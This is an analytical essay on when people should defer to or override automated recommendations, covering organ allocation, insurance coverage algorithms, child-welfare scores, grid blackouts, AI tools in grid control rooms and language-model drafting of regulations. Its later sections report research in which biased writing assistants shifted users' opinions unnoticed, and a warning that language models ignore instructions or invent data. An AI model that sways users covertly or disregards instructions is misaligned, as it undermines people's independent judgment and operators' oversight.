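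Out-of-sequence allocation has clearly grown, even with some cases missing from the data. He and colleagues cite a rate of about one in 45 transplanted organs in 2018. By 2024, OPOs were skipping candidates in 19% of transplants from deceased donors, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* in Becker's Hospital Review. Yu and colleagues put the figure for kidneys at 22.6%. For livers, the rate rose from 5% to 18% between 2019 and 2024, according to Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026) in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*.

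OPOs also began skipping people much earlier in the list. Among kidneys they placed out of sequence, the first bypass code appeared at a median of candidate 466 in 2020 and candidate 29 in 2024.

### The rescue argument and the legal reply

The OPOs' trade association, AOPO, calls the practice a rescue pathway. In March 2025 it argued that federal rules push OPOs to recover more organs while transplant centres have become more cautious about accepting them (AOPO, 2025). In 2023, 8,570 recovered kidneys went unused after more than 26 million offers, or roughly 3,000 offers each. A kidney deteriorates while the OPO works down the list, so calling a willing centre could save one that would otherwise be discarded.

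AOPO adds that centres had declined each rescued kidney more than 200 times on average. This could be consistent with a median first bypass at candidate 29, because a few kidneys with thousands of refusals would pull the average far above the typical case. The rescue argument is strongest for those kidneys, but the median suggests that OPOs were skipping people well before most kidneys had reached 200 refusals.

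OPOs rely on a "wastage" exception in the federal regulations. HRSA (2025) rejected their reading of it in a directive of 21 February, which says that only transplant centres can use the exception. Under the directive, if the intended patient can't use an organ the centre has received, the centre may give it to another suitable patient, but only if that particular organ would otherwise go to waste. A general wish to avoid waste isn't enough, and the centre must report the circumstances.

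This is the health department's interpretation, not a court ruling, but the distinction makes some sense. A centre whose patient has just developed a fever knows a fact that the match run didn't include, whereas an OPO that stops at candidate 29 is predicting that the next several hundred offers would be declined.

HRSA issued further orders that year. The OPTN had to produce a standard definition, and it told HRSA that some of the bypassing was consistent with policy. HRSA (2025) acknowledged this in June but adopted the definition, which counts bypass codes regardless of justification. The OPTN also proposed a threshold for heavy use of code 799 that would trigger a review. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan*, replied that there should be no acceptable threshold for breaking the rules. In August HRSA told OPOs that no variance for expedited placement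 was in force, and the health department opened a public dashboard. The rate for June 2025 was 15.2%.

### Does skipping people save kidneys?

Suppose organ procurement organizations place 100 kidneys out of sequence, and 20 of them would otherwise have gone unused. The practice then produces 20 extra transplants, and the other 80 kidneys go to different people than they would have under the ranked list. Whether anyone lost out therefore depends on how many of the kidneys would have gone unused, which nobody can observe directly.

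HRSA's argument on this point is weak. *Staying Compliant* points out that organ non-use rose along with out-of-sequence allocation, and that OPOs that bypass more people tend to have more unused organs. But an OPO with many hard-to-place kidneys would have more bypasses and more unused kidneys even if every bypass saved a kidney. Lynch cites a better comparison, which looks at changes within OPOs between 2020 and 2023. OPOs that increased out-of-sequence allocation more did not reduce discards more. Henson and colleagues likewise found no correlation between an OPO's use of out-of-sequence allocation for livers and its donor yield. These results are evidence that bypassing people does not save many organs, although an OPO might have bypassed more people because its organs were getting harder to place.

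Yu and colleagues tried to control for differences in quality by studying pairs of kidneys from the same donor. In 4,313 pairs, one kidney was allocated in sequence and the other out of sequence. The in-sequence kidney was accepted at a median of candidate 9, so centres evidently didn't regard these donors as unsuitable. The centre that had just accepted the first kidney was the obvious one to call if the aim was to find a willing centre quickly, yet only about 15% of the second kidneys went there in 2024. Over the whole period, the out-of-sequence kidneys also spent longer in cold storage, a median of 24.1 hours against 19.4, but the transplants lasted about equally well.

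The recipients differed too:

| | Out-of-sequence kidney | In-sequence kidney from the same donor |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 32.4% | 40.3% |
| Privately insured | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 17.1% | 10.2% |
| Median years on dialysis, among the rest | 2.7 | 4.7 |

So the practice favoured people who had waited less and were, on average, better off, though this doesn't mean anyone chose them for those reasons. A published rule lets people argue about such effects before the kidneys are allocated, unlike a phone call to a favoured centre.

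The pairs still can't show how many kidneys would have gone unused, because the study included only transplanted kidneys. One kidney in a pair may also have had a damaged artery or a cyst, which the national data don't record.

If OPOs had been rescuing many kidneys by placing them out of sequence, non-use should have risen after the federal crackdown. A study by He and colleagues compared the year from November 2024 with the year before. Out-of-sequence placement fell from 20.2% to 16.8% of transplanted kidneys, while the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 69.7% to 72.0%. This counts against the rescue argument, but the KDPI formula changed at the same time. OPOs also recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys, and the number of transplants fell by 155. The share transplanted would also have risen if OPOs had simply stopped recovering kidneys they didn't expect to place.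 And bypassing didn't fall significantly for the lowest-quality kidneys, where rescues seem most plausible.

There is fairly good evidence that many of the early bypasses weren't necessary, but only poor evidence on whether the late ones save kidneys. A trial could test the late ones by taking kidneys that centres had declined for, say, 200 candidates and randomly assigning them to a fast pathway or the normal list.

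The OPTN may make the fast pathway part of the rule. In January, its board heard a proposal, still at the concept stage, for hard-to-place kidneys, with set eligibility thresholds and time limits (OPTN, 2026). Several centres could consider a kidney at once, and it would go to the highest-ranked candidate whose centre accepted. *Fixing a Mismatch* similarly argues for giving nearby older patients priority for older kidneys, so that surgeons could place these kidneys quickly without leaving the sequence.

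OPOs remain under pressure from another federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which rates them partly on how many organs reach patients. Lynch denies that the two agencies' demands conflict. *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that CMS kept this approach in November and expects to open 35 service areas to competition. An OPO that fears losing its territory therefore has a reason to offer organs to the centre that usually accepts them.

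### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Many older Americans spend some weeks in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. Private insurers pay for these stays under Medicare Advantage, their version of the public insurance for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a program that estimates how much of this care a patient will need.

Families of two patients who had died sued in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) describes the case as a proposed class action alleging that the companies used the program to deny coverage in breach of patients' insurance agreements. The plaintiffs say the program overrode treating physicians' judgment and that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. That reversal rate would be troubling if accurate, but it isn't the program's error rate, because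 few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases than most.

UnitedHealth disputes the central claim. In Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial*, a spokesperson said that the tool is a guide for families and providers, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. But InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the health news site STAT that managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. That is a press report about internal documents, not a court finding. If it is accurate, the target would work much like the efficiency ratings at Wagner's hypothetical insurer.

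So far the court has decided only which claims can proceed and what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. In February 2025 it dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move* reports. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce documents in six of seven disputed categories. The documents include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

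In a further *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose expert declarations supporting a class action. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence that would protect premiums filed with a regulator from challenge. The patients' lawyers objected in their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company could have raised it months earlier. At that stage, no court had ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

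The case shows how easily the two reasons for following a system can be confused. Even if the program predicts very accurately that patients like this one stay 17 days, that doesn't determine whether this patient needs care on day 18. Medicare's coverage criteria do, and they are a public rule about medical need, not averages. An accurate prediction gives an insurer a reason to plan for a discharge on day 17, but it doesn't give the insurer authority to stop paying.

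Federal rules make the same distinction. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including the medical history and the physician's recommendations. CMS guidance that February allowed insurers to use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay, but they may not end coverage on the prediction alone and must reassess the patient first. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. The act covers state-regulated plans, while federal law governs most of what Medicare Advantage plans do.

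### When child-welfare screeners departed from wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. A program gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. The reason to defer to the score is accuracy, since the county adopted it in the hope of spotting dangerous cases better, not because families had agreed to a ranking.

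For some time after the launch, a technical fault miscalculated some of the program's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen. The workers had changed their decisions after the program arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

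Most of the bail judges who overrode a risk score did worse than the score. The call workers may have had an easier task because they spoke to the caller and could look up the family's records. A score that left out half of a family's history might well have looked odd to them. This is close to Meehl's broken-leg case, because the worker knew a fact that the program had missed. Workers have a much harder time noticing a prediction that is wrong despite correct inputs.

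The study also measured whether workers agreed with the corrected score, not whether children were safer. The corrected score could also be wrong, and it predicted whether the authorities would remove a child, which is their own decision. If they remove children from poor families more readily than other children in similar danger, a model that predicts removals perfectly will reproduce the difference.

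### Predicting cost when the need is health

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a clear case of this problem. US hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex illnesses. The developers had trained it to predict what each patient's care would cost, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients.

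But the hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients. Black patients tended to cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. At the score where the system automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

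An audit of the algorithm's accuracy that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have missed this. It might even have counted a doctor as mistaken for enrolling a very ill patient with a low score, since the patient could well have gone on to cost little. The override arithmetic in the second section works only if "right" means right about what the institution cares about.

Doctors had some say over who joined the programme, but their choices corrected only a small part of the bias. Each doctor saw individual patients, not the pattern across tens of thousands. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

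### Who may depart, and who deserves a reason

An OPO that skips a patient owes that patient a reason. A centre's record of usually accepting organs is a decent argument for a faster procedure that applies to everybody, but a poor one for letting each OPO invent its own. A centre that already holds an organ has a better claim to depart from the priority order, provided it can explain why that particular organ would otherwise have gone to waste. Even these departures need more scrutiny than they get, since patients can hardly object to being skipped if nobody tells them. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* notes that centres commonly depart from the priority order and that the OPTN doesn't track whether they had a clinical need to.

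People who think the rule is bad can ask the OPTN to change it, although authority over the rule is also in dispute. In a letter signed by patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that officials appeared to have overridden the unanimous advice of the OPTN's lung committee, and the groups asked how the officials had used the evidence. It is as reasonable to ask this of somebody who changes a ranking for everyone as of somebody who skips one person.

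In post-acute care, an insurer that stops paying should have to explain to the patient, from the patient's own condition, why the care is no longer necessary, because the insurer is taking something away. A reviewer who keeps paying after the projected date departs from a forecast, but not from any rule that gives the money to someone else. It would therefore be wrong to make the reviewer justify the extra days while accepting the projection as sufficient reason to end payment.

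A call worker in Allegheny County should be able to override a score by citing something a supervisor can check, such as a previous investigation that the program failed to count. A vaguer worry may also be worth acting on when a child could be in danger, but the county should record it separately and check later how often such worries were right. The hospital doctor need only say that the patient is very ill, without claiming to predict costs better than the algorithm. If several doctors keep giving that reason, the hospital should stop reviewing their overrides one by one and ask why it is ranking patients by cost.

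## Grid management: decisions made faster than people can act

An electricity grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so power stations have to produce as much as customers use at every moment. If a large station fails, the remaining generators make up the difference by drawing energy from their spinning rotors, which slow down. This lowers the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. If the frequency strays too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and each disconnection worsens the shortage.

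When a grid loses a power station, its frequency initially falls at a rate of about *fP*/(2*E*), where *f* is the normal frequency, *P* the lost power and *E* the energy stored in the rotors. In a hypothetical 50-hertz grid, the rotors store 90 gigawatt-seconds, enough to supply 30 gigawatts for three seconds. If this grid loses a 1.5-gigawatt station, the frequency starts falling by about 0.42 hertz per second. At that rate, it would take 2.4 seconds to reach 49 hertz, where European grids begin to cut off customers automatically. No operator could find the fault and phone a power station in that time. In practice, automatic controls on the other stations slow the fall.

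### What an operator can refuse

Grids therefore divide control into layers that work at different speeds:

| Time scale | Layer | What it does | Can an operator refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Protective relays | Disconnect a line, transformer or generator when current or voltage passes a set limit | No |
| Seconds or less | Automatic load shedding | Cuts off blocks of customers when the frequency falls too far | No |
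| Every few seconds | Automatic generation control | Tells selected power stations to raise or lower their output slightly | Only by suspending it or taking a station out of it |
| About every five minutes | Economic dispatch | Computes how much each station should produce next | Yes, by changing a limit or instructing a station directly |
| Minutes to hours | The operator's own actions | Switch lines and equipment, start stations, cut exports, order load shedding | Yes, including any software's advice on them |

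A relay acts without first giving anyone a recommendation they could override. A collision-avoidance system in an aircraft also leaves only seconds to act, but there the pilot moves the controls. With a relay, an engineer makes the decision beforehand by choosing the voltage at which it will disconnect a solar farm. Someone who accepts the manufacturer's default without asking whether it suits the grid is also deferring, perhaps years before the relay acts.

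Automatic generation control sends too many small corrections for anyone to judge each one. An operator who suspends it because it is behaving oddly is exercising what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, rather than correcting a single output. Operators only begin to override individual outputs at the dispatch stage.

### Economic dispatch and the cost of caution

The usual method is called security-constrained economic dispatch. A program looks for the cheapest combination of power station outputs that meets demand without exceeding the limit on any line. "Security" means that the flows must also stay safe if a line or power station suddenly fails, so the program may allow a line to carry less than it physically could.

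In an invented example, a town needs 200 megawatts (MW). Plant A produces electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour, but its line to the town can carry only 120 MW. Plant B, next to the town, produces electricity for $50 per megawatt-hour. If the plants produce *a* and *b* megawatts, the program minimises the hourly cost in dollars, 20*a* + 50*b*, subject to *a* + *b* = 200 and *a* ≤ 120. Since *b* = 200 − *a*, the cost is 10,000 − 30*a*. Each megawatt from plant A instead of plant B saves $30 an hour, so the program takes 120 MW from plant A and the remaining 80 MW from plant B.

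| Line limit | Plant A | Plant B | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | 120 MW | 80 MW | $6,400 |
| 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | $7,000 |

An operator who distrusts the line might cut its limit to 100 MW. The program then recalculates, and the town pays $600 more an hour. The override is worth the extra $600 only if it prevents a larger expected loss. If a failure would cost $6 million, the cut has to lower the chance of failure during that hour by more than 1 in 10,000.

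The operator can't learn much from experience about whether the cut was wise. Suppose it removes a 1-in-2,000 chance of failure each hour, which makes it worth $3,000 an hour, or five times its cost. Even without the cut, there would be a 95% chance of no failure over 100 such hours. A manager who sees $60,000 of extra costs and no blackout could easily conclude that the operator is overcautious.

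Looking at the operator's reason is more useful. The program takes the line limits as given, but a fire under the line or a faulty temperature sensor is a fact like the professor's broken leg, and it justifies a lower limit. General unease on a hot afternoon is a weaker reason, because whoever set the limit may already have allowed for heat.

### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from northern Ohio and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force found in its 2004 final report that alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had stopped working soon after 2:14 p.m. without alerting the operators. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. All three were carrying less than their rated limits, so a program that checked flows against those limits would not have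 detected a problem.

The operators thought the grid was in good shape because no alarm had sounded. Staff at neighbouring organisations phoned to report trouble, so the operators seem to have made an omission error, at least in the later part of that hour.

According to the task force, FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06, when a relay disconnected another major line because it treated a heavy overload as a short circuit. Within about seven minutes, the failure had spread across the region.

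Human intervention could have worked because the operators had 24 minutes between the loss of the third line and the start of the cascade, but they didn't have an accurate view of the grid's condition. A simple program that checked whether the alarms were running might have given them one. Automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage might also have prevented the cascade without the operators. But the relay that started the cascade was automatic too, so the accident doesn't support automation in general.

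### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was mainly a voltage problem. Unlike frequency, voltage can differ a lot from place to place. Operators control it largely through reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering any net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, so voltages tend to rise when less power flows.

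ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a media briefing, calls the event the first blackout of its kind in Europe. The briefing and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), a digest of the full report, give this sequence:

- **12:03 to 12:22:** Power on the grid swings back and forth in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France cut exports and reconnect lines, which calms the swings but raises the voltage.
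- **12:32:00:** Voltages start to climb at many points in Spain.
- **12:32:57:** A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it.
- **12:33:16 to 12:33:18:** Another 1,655 MW of large solar and wind generation disconnects because of high voltage.
- **12:33:19:** Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
- **12:33:21:** The alternating-current lines to France disconnect.

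Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the climb and the first of these disconnections, and 22 more before the two countries fell out of step. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have helped, but only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the swings pushed the voltage down, and had to reconnect them by hand.

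This is good evidence for automating the reactors. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. That doesn't quite prove that the idle reactors would have been enough. But according to ENTSO-E's briefing, the connected ones helped steady the voltage until 12:32, so connecting more would probably have helped.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) also favours automatic switching. EPRI, a US research institute, counted more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. It notes that the programs operators typically use to check the state of a grid may run only every five or ten minutes, so someone who switches equipment quickly can make several changes between checks. Iberdrola and Endesa, which both own power stations in Spain, paid for the review. They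 would presumably prefer attention to fall on the grid operator, but the panel also concluded that manual switching was too slow.

Other parts of the system were already automatic and made the problem worse. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose further. The panel also found that some plants' protection systems disconnected them at voltages they should have withstood, in some cases instantly.

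Automatic load shedding worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse, because it was meant for a shortage of generation. EPRI points out that it can make high voltage worse, presumably because cutting off customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded. Load shedding failed for a different reason in a smaller incident that July. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an area that lost its connections to the rest of the grid, leaving a gap between generation and demand too large for load shedding to correct.

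UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that even much more inertia, the resistance of spinning machines to changes in speed, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

More human intervention in the last minute would not have helped, but people had made relevant decisions much earlier. EPRI reports that a generator became unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it. Fewer power stations able to control voltage were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025. Gas-fired stations would have taken too long to start once the swings had begun. In the example of the two plants, this is like having to pay for plant B the evening before without knowing whether the line will cause trouble.

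Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, rejects the blame. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that power stations were supposed to provide. After the panel reported, it insisted that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The panel did find that several large conventional stations had fallen short on voltage control, which supports Red Eléctrica's argument but doesn't explain why so much reactor capacity stood idle. The panel assigned no liability. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists a Red Eléctrica expert among the panel's members, although engineers from Austria and Hungary led the panel.

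According to Power Magazine, the panel advised grid operators to switch reactors automatically. Enlit reports slightly more cautious advice, that experts should analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach. Some caution is sensible because the slower of the two swings that day repeated about every five seconds, and a badly tuned automatic switch might connect and disconnect reactors in time with it and make it worse.

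The engineer Janusz Bialek argues that the direct cause was an overlooked interaction between the swings and voltage stability (Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*). If he is right, then around 12:20 a tool that showed how reconnecting a line would affect the voltage could have helped the operators decide whether to do it. By 12:32 they needed equipment that acted automatically.

### AI in control rooms

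The AI tools that grid operators have tried recently are mostly used in the slower layers, where people can still refuse advice. The best-documented example is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid. Owners of lines and power stations send it requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance, and a wrong entry can cause errors in later grid safety studies.

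In 2025 CAISO began testing Genie, a tool from the software company OATI that uses language models to check these requests. According to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, written for CAISO, Genie looks for anomalies, retrieves past requests and operating procedures, and suggests next steps, but operators make the final decision. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that staff tested Genie's four agents, or specialised components, one at a time because AI systems can hallucinate. The aim was to make the pilot available in CAISO's systems by December.

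The tool was in daily use by 2026, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026). Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, summarises a panel discussion that his company convened, at which Gopinathan presented CAISO's work. He reports that the tool analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, while staff take about 40 hours to review a day's requests.

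These are a vendor's figures, and they measure speed. The article doesn't give the rate at which Genie misses errors. Suppose ten of each night's 500 requests contain a serious error and the tool flags nine. Staff who check only the flagged requests will let one bad request through every night, while staff who check everything will save much less time. Part of the panel's answer to a question about missed events was that a human provides a second line of defence, which is true only if the human reads some of the requests that Genie hasn't flagged.

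GovTech quotes OATI as saying that, to its knowledge, this was the first case of AI supporting real grid operations. That claim depends on a narrow definition of AI. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that many utilities had already run machine-learning projects, such as forecasting energy or predicting when equipment would need maintenance. A white paper on AI in real-time operations from NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, also found such tools already in use in November 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists more uses, including recommendations to operators in critical moments, but describes them only as things the software can do.

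Choi and colleagues at a US national laboratory developed eGridGPT, a research platform that combines language models with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. They call for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight before anyone relies on such tools. In December 2025 the laboratory, by then renamed NLR, presented slides titled *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. The slides list "deference to expertise", meaning respect for people with specialised knowledge, among the habits of organisations that run dangerous systems safely.

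Khuhro also describes work at another national laboratory, PNNL, whose researchers warn that language models invent data categories and sometimes ignore instructions. They add that out-of-date data could lead to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures. In their design, AI agents pass a proposed action to conventional software, which calculates whether it would overload a line or push a voltage out of range. This is a good check on a language model's arithmetic, but it doesn't help when the software's model of the grid is wrong, as a model with the official line limits would have been in Ohio in 2003.

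| Tool | Stage | Main source for that | What it does with its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie at CAISO | Pilot in 2025, reportedly in daily use in 2026 | CAISO for the pilot, OATI for daily use | Advises staff |
| eGridGPT | Research platform | The laboratory that built it | Supports operators' decisions |
| PNNL's agents | Research design | OATI's summary of a talk | Tests and recommends actions |

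OATI also calls parts of Genie "autonomous agents", but these analyse, monitor and advise. None of the accounts of the three tools describes a language model tripping a line or changing a generator's output by itself. The relays and load-shedding schemes that do act alone follow settings that engineers can read and test in advance.

### The operator's duty and authority

When the Ohio lines failed, North America's reliability standards were voluntary. Congress provided for mandatory ones in 2005, and NERC now writes and enforces them under federal supervision. Its standard TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable, either by acting directly or by instructing others. A power station or local utility that receives such an instruction must comply, even if doing so is expensive, unless it physically can't or complying would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

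A parallel standard, IRO-001, gives the same duty and power to reliability coordinators, who watch over larger regions. Choi and colleagues describe them as the ultimate authority on the reliability and stability of the US grid. When the flow exceeds one of the most critical limits, where a breach could start a cascade, operators have at most 30 minutes to bring it back down.

An operator in the two-plant example may therefore order plant A to produce less, even though the dispatch program recommends more and the order costs $600 an hour. The operator's duty is to keep the grid reliable, and following the program doesn't fulfill that duty if the operator knows the line is unsafe. The same authority allows operators to cut off customers' power, as FirstEnergy's operators needed to do in 2003.

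The standards also require these operators to hold a NERC certificate. European countries share no requirement for simulator training or certification, according to EPRI. That seems a serious gap if operators are to recognise, within minutes, that easing one problem is making another worse.

Newer customers may leave operators even less time to act. In May 2026 NERC published a voluntary guideline on very large users of electricity, including data centres and cryptocurrency mines (Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* (2026)). Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports that NERC has seen such users cut their demand, or make it swing rapidly, within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond. Even an operator with full authority over a data centre can't contact it by phone in two seconds, so any instruction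 about how fast it may drop its demand has to come before it connects.

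## Drafting: when the recommendation is a text

A bleed detector gives a radiologist one finding to accept or reject. A language model that drafts a benefit rule may give an official forty paragraphs, each containing several small choices, many of which have no correct answer. A 14-day appeal deadline may be harsh, but it isn't an error in the way a missed bleed is. The arithmetic of disagreement therefore applies only to the parts of a draft that are true or false, such as its citations.

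A draft also influences what the reviewer thinks about. A reviewer can leave the draft's 14-day time limit unchanged, but would have had to choose a limit if writing from scratch. They may fix three clumsy sentences, feel they have reviewed the text thoroughly, and never ask whether 14 days is long enough. They have then deferred on the time limit without noticing there was a decision to make. This usually isn't automation bias, because nothing in the file contradicts 14 days.

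### A benefit rule with two hidden decisions

Suppose an agency wants a rule for people whose benefit it has stopped because their income seems to have risen. An official asks a language model for a draft and mentions neither time limits nor evidence. This invented clause comes back:

> A claimant may request a review within 14 days of the date of the decision. The agency shall restore payment if the claimant establishes that their income did not exceed the limit.

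The draft reads well, and a reviewer who checks only the grammar and legal references will probably approve it. The reviewer has to ask about particular words to see what the draft settles.

| Words in the draft | What they settle | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "within 14 days" | How long a claimant has | Did the statute, the agency or the model supply this number? Can somebody in hospital apply late? |
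| "of the date of the decision" | When the clock starts | How many days remain once the letter arrives? |
| "restore payment" | Whether money stops during the review | Should payment continue until the review ends? |
| "if the claimant establishes" | Who loses when the evidence is missing | What happens if nobody can prove what the income was? |

If the letter takes six days to arrive, the claimant has eight days left, not 14. The burden of proof may matter even more. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a review, and for 300 of them the employer has closed and nobody can find the pay records. All 300 would lose the benefit under the draft, but would keep it if the second sentence ended "unless the agency establishes that their income exceeded the limit".

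A reviewer can notice these choices more easily by listing the questions the statute leaves open before reading the draft, much as a radiologist might read a scan before seeing the flag. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, suggests two other measures in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Reviewers should have the prompts that produced a text. In this example, they would see that nobody had asked for a 14-day limit. Officials should also consider asking the model more than once, because its answers vary. If five drafts contain three different time limits, the reviewer learns there is a choice to make. Ascher adds that agreement between outputs gives greater confidence. That is reasonable for a question of fact, but five drafts may share a time limit because it is a common convention in the model's training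 data.

A junior lawyer who copied the clause from an older rule could include the same 14 days, but a supervisor can ask where the number came from. The supervisor can also ask a language model, but its answer may be a plausible reason that had nothing to do with how it produced the text.

### Does a draft change the writer's mind?

An official might accept a clause without agreeing with it, but experiments on writing assistants suggest that the text can also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those who used it were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way.

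The suggestions may shift attitudes simply by putting arguments in front of people. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and they moved further than when people read similar suggestions as static text. Most participants did not notice the bias or its influence on them. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

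These are good experiments, but the participants wrote short texts with little at stake, and the researchers deliberately made the assistants biased. An official who knows the subject and has a settled policy may be harder to sway. The same official may be easier to sway on a minor point, such as when an appeal period starts, if they have no opinion on it yet, but neither experiment tested this.

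Participants also still did some of the writing. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, worries about officials who do none. Ascher quotes her warning that people who skip the writing can easily skip the thinking. A policy that seemed clear in a meeting can prove unclear when someone tries to write it down, although this is an argument from experience rather than a finding.

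### Gemini at the US Department of Transportation

In January 2026, ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration in December, where the presenter reportedly estimated that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work of writing regulations. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "we want good enough" and wanted a complete draft ready for White House review within 30 days of the idea for a rule. He thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

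At the demonstration, the presenter typed in a topic and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which a US agency announces a planned rule. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people would have to obey. The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into the preambles of these notices "word salad".

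A US agency must explain in a rule's preamble why it chose the rule, and courts can set the rule aside if the explanation doesn't hold up. Ascher (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that courts often check these explanations for factual and logical errors. If officials choose a rule and then ask Gemini for reasons, those reasons may be good, but they aren't why the officials chose the rule.

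The plan has since changed, at least on paper. A U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) AI policy, with a header dated 26 August, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a final action document. The policy doesn't mention Gemini or rulemaking by name. Its effective date is written as "JULY XX, 2026", so it is hard to tell when the policy took effect.

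The review requirement is better than proofreading, but it may come too late. The policy calls for human oversight at every phase of AI use, but it requires validation of results only for final documents, and a proposed rule is not normally a final action. By the time a rule is final, the draft has already determined what the public commented on. If the proposal contains a 14-day limit, people will argue about whether 14 days is too short, and perhaps nobody will ask who should carry the burden of proof.

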